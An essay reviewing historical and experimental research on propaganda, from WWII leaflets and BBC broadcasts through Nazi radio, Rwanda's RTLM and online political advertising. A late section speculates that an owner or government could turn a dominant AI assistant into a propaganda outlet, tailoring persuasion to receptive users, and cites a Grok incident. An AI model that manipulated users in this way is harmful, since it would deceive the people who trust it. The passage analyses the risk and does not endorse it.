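In *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II* (1948), the sociologists Shils and Janowitz used interrogations and monthly opinion polls of prisoners to study why German soldiers kept fighting after many had stopped expecting to win. They attributed this to the primary group, the few men in his company with whom a soldier lived and fought. He kept fighting, whatever he thought of the war, as long as that group held together under officers he trusted. Once it broke up, he thought mainly about staying alive.

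Most prisoners took little interest in politics or strategy. Germany began its last great offensive in the west in mid-December 1944, but of 140 prisoners captured on 23 and 24 December, only 35 percent had heard of it and 7 percent thought it significant. In a September poll of 634 prisoners, only 5 percent were worried about anything besides themselves and their families, although more than half thought Germany was losing or were unsure. Only one of 53 deserters and potential deserters in the Mediterranean gave a political reason.

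Confidence in Hitler was the exception. Over 60 percent of prisoners expressed confidence in him in nearly every poll between June 1944 and January 1945. In March 1945, when only a tenth thought Germany had any chance, a third still trusted him. Prisoners who admitted that the war was lost often said he must have a good reason for continuing it.

The leaflets that prisoners remembered fit this picture. Schramm (1954), in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*, reprinted the figures:

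| Theme remembered | Late December 1944 | Early January 1945 | Late January 1945 | Early February 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and good treatment for those who surrender | 63% | 65% | 59% | 76% |
| Military news | 15% | 17% | 19% | 30% |
| Germany's hopeless strategic position | 13% | 12% | 25% | 26% |
| Attacks on German leaders | 7% | 5% | 4% | 8% |

A promise of good treatment made surrender seem less dangerous to a German soldier who might already be considering it. He could act on the promise without turning against Hitler or even wanting Germany to lose.

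These figures show what prisoners remembered, which may differ from what persuaded them. They leave out prisoners who could recall no theme, and they don't show how many leaflets of each kind the Allies dropped. A man who has just surrendered also has good reason to remember a promise about how his captors will treat him. The interviews missed soldiers who died fighting or got away, and a committed Nazi in an Allied camp might well have claimed to have no interest in politics.

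The sample also came from outside the Eastern Front, where most of the German army fought, so it was a poor basis for a general theory of that army. Fritz's *We are trying . . . to change the face of the world* recounts the historian Omer Bartov's later argument that ideology was decisive in the east. Casualties there destroyed primary groups so quickly that loyalty to them could hardly have held the army together. Bartov gave more weight to indoctrination and brutal discipline.

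In *Propaganda and Combat Motivation* (2019), Barber and Miller tested the effect of ideology by combining German soldiers' combat records with estimates of how well they could have received Nazi radio. Soldiers with greater potential exposure were more likely to win medals for bravery, after allowing for their backgrounds and rough measures of how much combat they saw. Medals are an imperfect measure of motivation because officers decide who gets them, and soldiers who could receive the broadcasts didn't necessarily listen. Still, the result suggests that Shils and Janowitz underrated political belief, and Allied leaflets had to compete with years of Nazi propaganda.

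### Bombs, broadcasts and treason trials

*Bombs, Broadcasts and Resistance* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2020) relied mainly on court records instead of interviews. It used the cases of almost 2,000 people tried in 1943 and 1944 before the People's Court, whose judges the Nazis had hand-picked. The files showed where each person had resisted and roughly when they began. The offences ranged from defeatist remarks to the July 1944 plot to kill Hitler.

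Heavily bombed towns had more resisters, but those towns may already have differed politically, so the economists found two natural experiments.

One comparison relied on the range of the B-17, the main American bomber, which could carry a full load about 985 kilometres from its bases in eastern England. The Allies bombed 53 percent of the towns within that range and 9 percent of those beyond it. Towns just inside the limit should otherwise resemble those just outside. Among 357 towns within about 168 kilometres of the line, those inside received about 15 percent more bombs and had about 1.9 percent more new resistance cases. At that ratio, doubling the bombs would raise resistance by roughly 12 percent.

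The other method relied on the wind. Strong wind shortened a bomber's range whichever way it blew, because a plane with a tailwind on the way out had a headwind on the way home. Crews therefore tended to bomb nearer towns on windy days. The economists used daily wind speeds and each town's distance from England to predict how many bombs would fall on it. They then checked whether more people began to resist in the months when the weather favoured bombing. By this method, doubling the bombs raised the number of new resistance cases by 4.8 percent.

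The economists' VoxEU column gave a range of 4.8 to 19 percent. Their 2021 revision of the paper lowers the top of the range to 12.2 percent, although the aircraft-range method gives more than 20 percent when it includes towns further from the line.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. In any given month, fewer than one town in a hundred had a new case. To include the towns with none, the economists added one to every count before taking logarithms, and with counts this small the results can't be read simply as percentages. Next month's bombing cannot cause this month's resistance, but in a check of the wind method its estimated effect was almost three-quarters as large as that of the current month's bombing. That estimate was so imprecise that it could be due to chance.

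More policing after raids might also have produced more trials, but allowing for the number of arrests in each town and month barely changed the estimate.

A 12 percent rise would have added only about 240 people to the 2,000 defendants, in a country of some 70 million. The courts tried only a fraction of those who resisted, so the true increase would be larger, but nothing in these records suggests that Germany was close to a revolt.

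The economists then tested whether the BBC made a difference by comparing towns whose signal was clearer or weaker because of distance and terrain. Using the original forms from the American bombing survey, they found that people in places with better reception listened to the BBC more and were more likely to call German news biased. But reception had little effect on what people did, as an improvement of one standard deviation was associated with only 0.32 percent more resistance cases.

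Radio seems to have mattered more in combination with bombs. Doubling the bombs raised new cases by 8.3 percent where reception was best and had an effect close to zero where it was worst. Adena and colleagues calculated that improving reception by one standard deviation would have produced as much extra opposition as 25 percent more bombing. The combined effect of radio and bombing is the study's most important result about propaganda, but also one of its weakest statistically. If radio made no difference to the effect of bombing, chance would still produce a result this strong nearly one time in ten.

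### The pilots whose home towns burned

The same study covered 352 of Germany's most successful fighter pilots, a group with little reason to dislike the regime. They shot down an average of 1.94 aircraft a month. After the first raid on a pilot's home town, his monthly total fell by 0.42 to 0.57, or roughly 20 to 30 percent. His risk of death or serious injury also fell, by about a quarter on most estimates. The economists infer that these pilots had begun to take fewer risks.

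Disruption at the airfields is an unlikely explanation, because most pilots flew from bases far from home, and the effect was if anything larger for those based farthest away. But the study had to use each pilot's birthplace as his home town, and the estimates that allow for changes over time and differences between squadrons are only marginally significant. The records also contain no evidence of what the pilots were thinking. A pilot who had just learned that his home town had been bombed may have flown cautiously out of grief or distraction while remaining a loyal Nazi.

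The result fits Shils and Janowitz's finding that soldiers worried mostly about their families. It also shows that a message can be much weaker than the event it describes. In Shils and Janowitz's leaflet figures, no more than 8 percent of prisoners remembered a leaflet about the bombing of German cities.

### The BBC and the Italian partisans

Some of the BBC's listeners in Italy were already armed. German troops occupied the north and centre of the country after September 1943, and partisans fought them and Mussolini's remaining forces until May 1945. The BBC's Italian news bulletins often ended with coded messages for particular groups, for instance to tell them when to expect a parachute drop. Gagliarducci and colleagues' 2017 version of *War of the Waves* gives examples such as "The hen laid an egg".

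The published version of *War of the Waves* (Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues, 2020) used sunspots as a natural experiment. The BBC's signal reached Italy by bouncing off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. Sunspots change how well this layer reflects radio waves, and the effect on reception varies with distance from the transmitter. After allowing for the month and for fixed differences between places, the economists could treat the remaining changes in reception as random.

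No monthly record of partisan attacks exists, so the study counted episodes in which German or fascist forces killed people in response to resistance. The 5,873 municipalities studied had about one such episode for every 20 months of observation. When the signal improved by one standard deviation, the number of episodes rose by about three times the average, or about twice the average in a statistical model better suited to rare events. More than two-thirds of the additional episodes had civilian victims, so much of the harm fell on people who had never heard the messages.

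This effect is suspiciously large. The standard deviation includes differences between north and south and between summer and winter, so a typical change due to sunspots would have been smaller than one standard deviation. The economists also checked violence unrelated to resistance, such as racial killings, and report no significant effect. But relative to its average, the estimated increase in that violence was nearly as large as the increase in reprisals for partisan attacks, though less precise. The check therefore can't rule out that something other than partisan activity was driving the violence.

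If the effect is real, it probably came mainly from coordinating partisans who were already active rather than from recruiting new ones. Reception in earlier months made no difference, whereas a broadcast that changed people's minds should have kept influencing them. Instructions, such as when to collect weapons, go out of date within days. The effect was also stronger around the time Allied troops liberated an area, and the economists found no effect for two other sets of stations that mainly broadcast propaganda.

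Their evidence from Allied bombing is less persuasive. In the 2017 version, better BBC reception had a larger effect where bombing was heavy near the time of liberation, which they took as a sign that partisans were coordinating with the Allies. In the published version, the effect was smaller during bombing of fixed targets, and they suggest this was because the BBC had warned partisans to stay away. Neither result is a strong test of coordination if opposite results can both support it.

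Counting reprisals also misses most persuasion. A shopkeeper who came to hate the occupation because of the BBC, but stayed at home, would not appear in these records. To look for lasting changes in opinion, the economists compared the 1946 election results with earlier reception and found no link, though they acknowledge that this comparison is weaker than their main one. The study is good evidence that radio helped fighters to act, but only modest evidence that it converted few other people.

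### Friendlier audiences at home

Governments also tried to motivate their own side, which should have been easier because no censor blocked the message and the audience had no reason to regard its source as an enemy. The American army commissioned the Hollywood director Frank Capra to make seven films called *Why We Fight*. According to Cardwell's *Film and Motivation* (1991), they were meant for soldiers who had grown up amid bitter arguments over whether America should stay out of foreign wars.

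The psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues tested several of the films and published the results in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949). They showed a film to some groups of soldiers but not to others, then gave both a questionnaire disguised as a general survey. Men who had seen the film about the Battle of Britain knew much more about the battle and had changed some of their opinions about it, but they were hardly any more willing to fight. A single film may be too little to change how a man feels about risking his life, and the army had already been trying to influence these soldiers for months. Still, the experiment had a captive audience and a fair comparison group, so it is strong evidence that people can learn what a propagandist wants them to know without becoming any more willing to act.

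The singer Kate Smith had more success when she asked for something easier. In September 1943 she spoke repeatedly on American radio over about 18 hours, urging listeners to buy war bonds, and took some $39 million in pledges. The sociologist Robert Merton interviewed 100 listeners for *Mass Persuasion* (1946). Many took her exhausting effort as proof that she was sincere, though they doubted the sincerity of other people selling bonds. Most buyers already approved of the bonds, and Smith gave them a reason to telephone that day. Merton had no comparison group, so he couldn't tell how many buyers would have bought bonds later anyway.

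### Credible news, visible events and people ready to act

Broadcasters addressing an enemy audience had no trusted star like Kate Smith, so they had to earn trust in another way. The BBC tried to do this by reporting British defeats, sometimes before German radio had announced the victories. A 1940 British directive on propaganda to Italy put facts first because Italians had heard a distorted version of events for years. Hovland's team found some support for frankness in a separate experiment on how long the war with Japan would last. Mentioning the opposing arguments worked better on soldiers who initially disagreed, while a one-sided case worked better on those who already agreed.

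Many people in enemy countries listened to the BBC. In a survey in Sicily after the Allied landings, 61 percent said they had listened, although some may have wanted to please the occupiers. In Germany, where people could be imprisoned for listening and executed for spreading the news, the BBC guessed that it had 10 to 15 million listeners by 1944. The Gestapo had estimated that about a million people listened to the Christmas programme in 1941. The BBC had reason to overestimate its audience, but even if the true figure was much lower, many Germans listened and very few became resisters.

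The Nazis tried to discredit the Allies' messages by drawing attention to who had sent them. Some German units stamped captured leaflets "Hostile Propaganda" and let them circulate. The garrison commander at Boulogne told his men in September 1944 that the leaflets showed how badly the Allies needed the port. This approach didn't require refuting what the leaflets said, but it became harder to sustain as the front approached.

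Events undermined Germans' trust in official news in a way that foreign broadcasters could not. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, had boasted that people could call him Meier if a single bomb fell on Berlin, and Berliners later called the air-raid sirens "Meier's trumpets". Kirwin, in a thesis on Nazi propaganda, traces a similar loss of trust to the defeat at Stalingrad in the winter of 1942–43. As official news about the war became less accurate, Germans relied more on rumours, foreign radio and what soldiers told them about the front. This may be why the BBC had more effect in heavily bombed towns, where listeners could compare its reports with what they saw around them.

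Germany and Italy differed most in whether people who believed Allied propaganda could act on it. Germans who believed the broadcasts from London usually had no partisan brigade to join, while Italy's partisans grew from a few thousand in the autumn of 1943 to tens of thousands a year later. The Italian partisans were scattered in small brigades that struggled to coordinate, so a coded sentence on the radio could help them more than any argument.

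## When control of the media did move populations

The strongest evidence against the sceptics' view that populations are hard to influence comes from governments that run their own country's radio stations or schools. They have a much easier task than the BBC, which had to get past jamming, the Gestapo and years of Nazi propaganda before it could persuade anyone in Germany.

### One radio network under two governments

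*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2013) uses the 1933 change in German radio's political slant as a natural experiment. Stations carried almost no politics in the late 1920s until the government introduced political news with a mild anti-Nazi slant in 1929. The government also kept the Nazis and the Communists off the air during the election campaigns of 1930 and July 1932. Hitler took control of the network after becoming chancellor on 30 January 1933, and the Nazis filled it with daily propaganda until the election of 5 March.

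The economists used the position and power of the transmitters to estimate signal strength in more than 900 districts. They then compared it with changes in the Nazi vote:

- Between 1928 and 1930, the Nazis' share of the national vote rose from 2.6 to 18.3 percent. Where the signal was one standard deviation stronger, it rose by 0.7 points less.
- At the two elections of 1932, when the slant of the news stayed the same, signal strength made no difference to how much the Nazi vote changed.
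- Between November 1932 and March 1933, the Nazi share rose from 33.1 to 43.9 percent. Where the signal was one standard deviation stronger, it rose by 0.5 points more.

The main objection is that engineers put the transmitters near large populations, so districts with good reception differed from the rest in other ways. But a fixed difference between districts can't easily explain why good reception held the Nazis back in 1930 and helped them in 1933. Reception also had no relation to the Nazi vote in 1928, before the stations carried political news. A harder problem is that the Nazis also banned newspapers, attacked Social Democratic meetings and arrested Communist leaders in those five weeks. If they did more of this in places with good reception, the estimated effect of radio includes some of the effect of terror.

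Even taken at face value, the effect was modest. The economists calculate that without the takeover of radio, the Nazis' vote share in March 1933 would have been 1.2 percentage points lower, a difference of about a tenth of their gain since November. The Nazis aimed much of the propaganda at poor workers, who rarely owned a radio. The economists also estimate that the Nazi broadcasts had a lower persuasion rate than the anti-Nazi news of the previous three years.

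It is also unclear whether the Nazi broadcasts did more than cancel the effect of the earlier news. In March 1933, voters in districts with good reception were no more likely to vote Nazi than voters in similar districts with poor reception. But when the economists followed each district over time, they found that the broadcasts increased the Nazi vote.

The effect of radio depended on who controlled it. The same network slowed the Nazis under one government and helped them under the next, so radio did not inherently favour dictators.

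Controlling the radio network did not save the Weimar government, though. It dominated political broadcasting for three years, yet the Nazi vote reached 37.3 percent in July 1932, during an economic depression. Hitler then became chancellor through negotiations among politicians, and control of radio came with the office. Chancellor Franz von Papen's government had brought the regional stations under central state control in the second half of 1932, which made them easier for Hitler to use.

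### Hate radio in Rwanda

Extremists from the Hutu majority controlled the Rwandan station RTLM, which began broadcasting in July 1993. After they seized power in April 1994, the station became in effect a government broadcaster, while the government was organising the murder of the Tutsi minority. Its presenters called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to exterminate them. At least 500,000 Tutsis died in about three months.

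Rwanda is so hilly that one village could pick up the station while another nearby could not. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) compared villages within the same commune, a small administrative district. It adjusted for each village's altitude and distance from the transmitter, so the remaining differences in reception came largely from whether a hill blocked the signal. It measured participation in the killing by the number of people local courts later prosecuted in each of 1,065 villages.

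Participation was 12 to 13 percent higher where radio coverage was one standard deviation greater. Militia violence also rose in villages whose neighbours could hear the station, which suggests that listeners recruited people nearby. Yanagizawa-Drott adds the two effects and attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10 percent of the total, to the station. Roughly 22,000 of them were in the militias, and 16,000 of those joined because of coverage in neighbouring villages.

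He found no such effect for Radio Rwanda, the state station, whose broadcasts were much less extreme. The effect therefore seems to have come from the content of RTLM's broadcasts rather than from access to a radio.

The main objection is that the estimate rests on where people could have heard RTLM, and no data exist on who listened. A critique summarised by FIRE, an American group that campaigns for free speech, questions on these grounds whether the broadcasts contributed meaningfully to the killing. Prosecutions are also an imperfect count of killers, although Yanagizawa-Drott found a similar pattern in a household survey that recorded deaths.

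The political scientist Straus, in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, had earlier challenged the popular belief that radio drove the genocide. He compared four guesses at the station's range with the dates violence began, and none fitted well. The international tribunal that convicted the station's founders listed only about ten cases of a broadcast naming people or places that were then attacked. Straus pointed out that even 200 such cases would be a tiny fraction of the violence. He concluded that radio had a "marginal but real" effect, mainly by coordinating local elites and spurring on a few key people. He held to this view in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019).

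These two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because Straus mostly examined when the killing started, while Yanagizawa-Drott estimated how many people joined in. If 10 percent of the perpetrators acted because of the station, the other 90 percent would have taken part without it.

But the two accounts rely on conflicting information about the transmitters. Yanagizawa-Drott used figures from the Rwandan broadcasting agency, according to which the transmitter on Mount Muhe was ten times as powerful as the one in the capital, Kigali. Straus cites a radio technician who testified that the Mount Muhe transmitter was the weaker one. If the technician was right, much of the coverage map is wrong, and so is the estimate based on it.

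RTLM also told Hutus that the government would not punish them for killing Tutsis or taking their property, and that anyone who refused would count as an accomplice of the enemy. Militias and soldiers killed thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide, which made the threat credible. Listeners who obeyed may have acted out of fear or greed rather than conviction.

### Beliefs that outlasted the regime

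The German and Rwandan radio studies measured what people did while the propagandists were in power. *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) examines whether indoctrination lasts, using national surveys from 1996 and 2006 that asked Germans seven questions about Jews. One question, which Voigtländer and Voth quote in *Taught to hate*, was whether Jews were trying to exploit their victim status for financial gain.

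Half a century after the regime fell, Germans who had grown up under the Nazis were still much more antisemitic than those born earlier or later. The share who gave extreme answers across the survey questions was two to three times as high as in the population as a whole.

Voigtländer and Voth think the effect probably came from schooling rather than radio or cinema. It was largest in districts that had supported antisemitic parties before 1914. Voth told the *Jerusalem Post* (Sokol, 2015) that indoctrination has to fit "something people already believe".

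This is a weaker natural experiment than the hills of Rwanda, because Germans who went to school under Hitler also lived through the war and the defeat when they were young. Old age can't explain their antisemitism, since people born earlier were less antisemitic. The differences between districts also point to indoctrination, because there is no obvious reason why the war would have increased antisemitism mainly in places that had voted for antisemites decades before. But parents in those places may have taught their children the same prejudices, and the survey can't separate what the children learned at home from what they learned at school.

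### Audiences that moved the other way

Propaganda that works on a sympathetic audience can backfire on a hostile one. Adena and colleagues looked for this effect in German towns, measuring local prejudice by whether the inhabitants had massacred Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50. Other researchers had found that towns where these massacres took place were also more antisemitic in the twentieth century.

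In towns with a history of massacres, better reception of Nazi radio was associated with more antisemitic acts, such as sending hostile letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. In towns that had Jewish residents in 1349 but no massacre, better reception was associated with fewer such acts. The economists infer that the broadcasts changed some people's minds, making some more antisemitic and others less. If radio had only told antisemites that they could act without fear of punishment, it would not have reduced antisemitic acts anywhere. Still, the test depends on events six centuries earlier being a good guide to what people thought in the 1930s.

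Russian television had a similarly uneven effect in Ukraine in 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea. Only some Ukrainian communities could receive analogue broadcasts from Russia. In *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018) compared votes in communities with and without reception, and also conducted a survey. They estimate that Russian television substantially increased the average vote for pro-Russian candidates and parties in that year's presidential and parliamentary elections. It seems to have changed how people voted rather than who turned out.

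Russian television had the largest effect on people who already leaned towards Russia. Among those who leaned the other way, the broadcasts could reduce support for pro-Russian candidates. Peisakhin and Rozenas, in *When does Russian propaganda work — and when does it backfire?*, conclude that the broadcasts pushed people on both sides further towards the extremes. The average effect therefore understates how many people the broadcasts influenced. Jun and Lee warn that this can happen whenever there is a backlash.

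Places within reach of Russian transmitters tend to be near Russia and might have been friendlier to it anyway, so the result depends on comparing places that were alike in everything but reception. Viewers who liked Russia were also probably more willing to watch.

### Monopoly, time and a willing audience

Four conditions might explain why propaganda had an effect in these cases: one side controlled the channel, people were exposed to it for years, they already leaned towards the message, and the propagandist could reward or punish them. Few of the cases met all four.

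| | One side controlled the channel | Length of exposure | Audience already inclined to agree | Could reward or punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German radio, March 1933 | Yes, but some rival newspapers survived | Five weeks | A third had voted Nazi in November | Yes |
| RTLM in Rwanda | Largely, though listeners had other stations | About a year | Not measured directly | Yes |
| Nazi schooling | Almost completely | Up to twelve years | Largest effect where antisemitism was already strong | Yes |
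| Russian television in Ukraine | No | Probably years | Largest effect on people who leaned towards Russia | Very little |

The evidence is strongest for predisposition. It mattered in the Nazi schooling study, the Ukrainian study, and the German towns with a history of massacres. A propagandist can do great harm by strengthening a prejudice, but this is different from turning a population against its own convictions.

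When Russia held its 1999 parliamentary election, only one national television channel was independent of the government, and about a quarter of the population could not receive it. In *Media and Political Persuasion*, Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011) estimate that the channel cut the vote for the government's party by 8.9 percentage points, several times the effect of the Nazi takeover of radio. A media monopoly may therefore get much of its power from keeping dissenting views off the air.

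Five weeks of Nazi radio had some effect on votes, so long exposure doesn't seem necessary to move them. Long exposure probably matters more for how long a belief lasts, but only the schooling study measured beliefs decades later, and it did so by comparing people born at different times. The people it found most antisemitic had been children or teenagers under the Nazis, so the result may not apply to adults.

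Regimes that controlled the media could also reward and punish people, so it is hard to say how much of the effect came from propaganda alone. Adena and colleagues estimate that the Nazi Party would have had 13 percent fewer members in 1933 without radio propaganda. But by then membership could help a person's career, and some recruits may have joined for that reason. A persuader that has no police force and cannot offer jobs should expect a smaller effect.

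These cases are also famous, and researchers chose them partly because the propaganda seemed to have worked. The Weimar government controlled political radio and lost anyway, and there may be many less famous failures that nobody has studied.

### If one company or government controlled the assistant

A company whose AI assistant dominated the market would have some of these broadcasters' advantages. People might consult it for years, trust it on most subjects, and seldom compare its answers with anything else. A government that controlled the company could also reward and punish people. This might move a population by about one percentage point, as the Nazi takeover of radio did, or it might shape a generation, as Nazi schooling seems to have done. The effect would depend largely on whether people could still easily turn to a rival assistant or an independent newspaper.

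Backfire may also constrain an AI system less. The Nazis broadcast the same programmes to sympathetic and hostile towns, but an assistant could argue its case to users inclined to agree and stay neutral with the rest.

The German case is also a reason to ask who might control an assistant later. Papen's ministers centralised German radio to strengthen their own government, and within months Hitler controlled it. An assistant's owner can change its behaviour for every user at once. In May 2025, an unauthorised change made the chatbot Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An assistant that is fair today could therefore become a propaganda outlet under a new owner or government, and its users would already be in the habit of trusting it.

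## Whether election campaigns and advertising change votes

Candidates in a democracy have few of the advantages that the Nazis or RTLM had. They can't silence their opponents or punish people who ignore them, and they usually have months rather than years. But campaigns provide the best evidence on mass persuasion, because researchers can run randomised trials on them.

### The minimal effects tradition

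In 1940 the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet observed voters in Erie County, Ohio, as they made up their minds. They interviewed the same 600 residents every month from May to November, while Franklin Roosevelt ran against Wendell Willkie for a third term as president. This design, called a panel, let them see who had changed sides and ask why.

*The People's Choice* (1944) reported that only 8 percent of the panel switched from one party to the other between May and October. Another 53 percent stayed with the party they had started with, and 14 percent moved from indecision to the party that their religion, income and place of residence would have predicted. The remaining quarter wavered or showed no clear effect.

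People who did change their minds often mentioned conversations with friends and relatives. Lazarsfeld and his colleagues suggested that ideas pass from newspapers and radio to "opinion leaders", who follow politics closely, and from them to everyone else. A friend can reach people who avoid political news and adapt an argument to the listener.

A Facebook experiment with 61 million users in November 2010 gives some support to this idea. Some users saw a message encouraging them to vote, and others saw the same message with pictures of friends who had voted. According to *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of fake news that tabulates earlier experiments, the version with friends raised the number of people who said they had voted by about 2 percent and made those users' close friends about 0.2 percent more likely to vote.

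Joseph Klapper summarised two decades of research in *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960). He concluded that the media mostly reinforce existing views, because people choose what to read, interpret it to suit themselves, and talk it over with like-minded friends. He expected larger effects on new issues, where people had no opinion to defend.

Critics replied that Klapper's tradition had looked for the wrong effects. In 1968 Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and found that their ranking closely matched the amount of news coverage each issue received. They called this agenda setting. News about crime, for example, could make people think about crime when they vote, even if it didn't change their opinions about it. The match might have arisen because news and voters were both responding to real events,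 but Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder later ruled this out in experiments that added stories on a subject to a week of television news. Viewers came to consider that subject more important.

The sociologist Todd Gitlin objected in 1978 that studies lasting a few months miss slow change. He also thought it a mistake to treat reinforcing existing views as a lack of influence, since a government may only want to keep people loyal. Both objections weaken the claim that the media have little power, but they give little support to the belief that a campaign can convert large numbers of voters before election day.

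### Experiments on real campaigns

By the early 2000s many political scientists considered the minimal effects view outdated. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, revived it by pooling 40 earlier field experiments and adding nine of their own. They estimated that contact from an American campaign in the last two months before a general election changes about one vote in 800. They thought the earlier studies could justify an estimate of one in 175 at most.

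For their own studies they worked with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers door to door. It first recruited voters to an online survey on many subjects, so that they would be unlikely to connect the survey with a later visit. Canvassers then gave some of the people who answered the door a political pitch and others an unrelated message. The follow-up surveys went only to people who had come to the door, so the experiments compared voters who had all spoken to a canvasser. An inattentive audience therefore can't explain the lack of effect.

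Incompetence can't explain it either, because the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor. The most useful comparison comes from North Carolina in the autumn of 2016, where canvassers ended their visits by leaving leaflets about two other contests. The leaflets raised support by about 9 points in a state Supreme Court race with no party labels. In the race for governor, the estimate was less than half as large and could have been due to chance. Party labels are a likely reason for the difference, although people probably also knew less about the judges.

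Advertising could still have large effects on some people even if its average effect is small. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, looked for such effects in 59 experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign. They showed 34,000 people either one or more of 49 campaign advertisements or an advertisement for car insurance. The campaign advertisements moved opinions of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They also moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, but this could have been chance. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally, and attacks worked about as well as positive advertisements. These results suggest that matching the message to the audience may not gain much, although nobody had written these advertisements for individual viewers.

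### Online advertising and social media

A pollster complained that experiments on single messages are like testing whether potato chips are unhealthy by giving people one chip. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested repeated exposure over a campaign. For eight months in 2020, the left-leaning organisation Acronym spent $8.9 million on online advertisements against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five closely contested states, withholding them from a randomly chosen control group. Facebook found accounts for about 60 percent of the people Acronym wanted to reach, and the people it found saw an average of 754 advertisements each.

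Because ballots are secret, the researchers could measure whether people voted but not whom they voted for. Average turnout didn't change, but it rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. That difference is only just statistically significant, and the researchers had already seen the early-voting data when they decided to divide people by their support for Trump. The study also left out everyone over 55, because Acronym had lost some of its records.

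Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025) reproduced these results in *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*. But when they analysed the data with a causal forest, a machine-learning method, they also found a larger and statistically significant effect on average turnout. They attributed the difference to the method and did not dispute the original findings.

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) tested both parties' advertising at once. For six weeks before the 2020 election, Meta removed all political advertisements from the feeds of some of the study's 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on users' knowledge, political polarisation, turnout or opinion of Trump. One reason may be that campaigns were mostly addressing their own supporters.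 Of the presidential advertisements that Facebook users saw, 46 percent asked for donations and only 26 percent tried to persuade.

In 2016, Twitter users saw far fewer posts from Russian influence accounts than from politicians and news media. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked surveys of 1,496 Americans to their Twitter feeds. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained 4 posts a day from Russian accounts, 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media. Strong Republicans, most of whom would have voted for Trump anyway, received about nine times as many of the Russian posts as Democrats or independents did.

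Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between seeing these posts and changing one's vote. In 95 percent of their simulations, the accounts added less than 0.7 points to Trump's vote among Twitter users. They compared this with his 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, but he won Michigan by only 0.23 points. Twitter users were about a fifth of American adults, so a 0.7-point gain among them would have added about 0.3 points to his margin in the whole electorate. That might have decided Michigan, but he would have won the presidency without Michigan. The study was observational, so it can't establish what the posts caused.

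Algorithms that decide which posts people see may matter more than advertisements. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important, such as crime and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. The researchers detected no effect on which party people identified with.

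Switching X's algorithm off did not reverse the change. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in their feeds afterwards. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found almost no political effect from switching the algorithm off. But as Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* explains, those experiments couldn't show whether the algorithms had already influenced people. The X result looks like agenda setting, and suggests that a platform's owner may have more influence than the campaigns that advertise there.

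### No effect, or none detected

When researchers report "no detectable effect", they mean that chance alone could easily have produced the difference they found. The true effect might be zero, or the study might have been too small to detect a real one. Which is more likely depends on the range of effects that fit the data.

Aggarwal and colleagues could rule out a change in average turnout of more than a third of a percentage point, which is negligible for most purposes. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) produced a much less precise estimate. They ran Facebook and Instagram advertisements that appeared more than 1.1 million times and compared voting precincts. Allcott and colleagues calculated the effect as slightly below zero votes gained per 1,000 appearances, with a margin of error of about 16 votes either way, so that study alone could not show whether the advertisements were useless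 or very effective.

Allcott and colleagues' estimate for votes is more precise, but it is not clearly zero. They estimated that seeing the Facebook advertisements gained a user's own party about 20 net votes per 1,000 people, with a plausible range from a loss of 2 to a gain of 42. (A person who switches candidates counts as two net votes.) The estimate of 20 is equivalent to about 14 votes per $1,000 spent, compared with an earlier estimate of 6 for television. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers concluded that the advertisements had at most a minimal political impact but may still have been worth buying.

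In another part of the same project, some Facebook users deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the election. This reduced Trump's net votes by an estimated 26 per 1,000 people, according to figures reported by Nieman Lab (2024). The result would have been statistically significant on its own, but it narrowly missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance to account for the number of outcomes they were testing. It is therefore too uncertain to show either that Facebook helped Trump or that it had no effect on votes.

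### Where votes and attitudes do move

The spread of Fox News shows that partisan media can change votes. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared more than 9,000 towns, about a fifth of which had the channel on cable by November 2000. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 points more in the towns with Fox than in similar towns without it. They estimated that Fox convinced 3 to 28 percent of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how they counted the audience.

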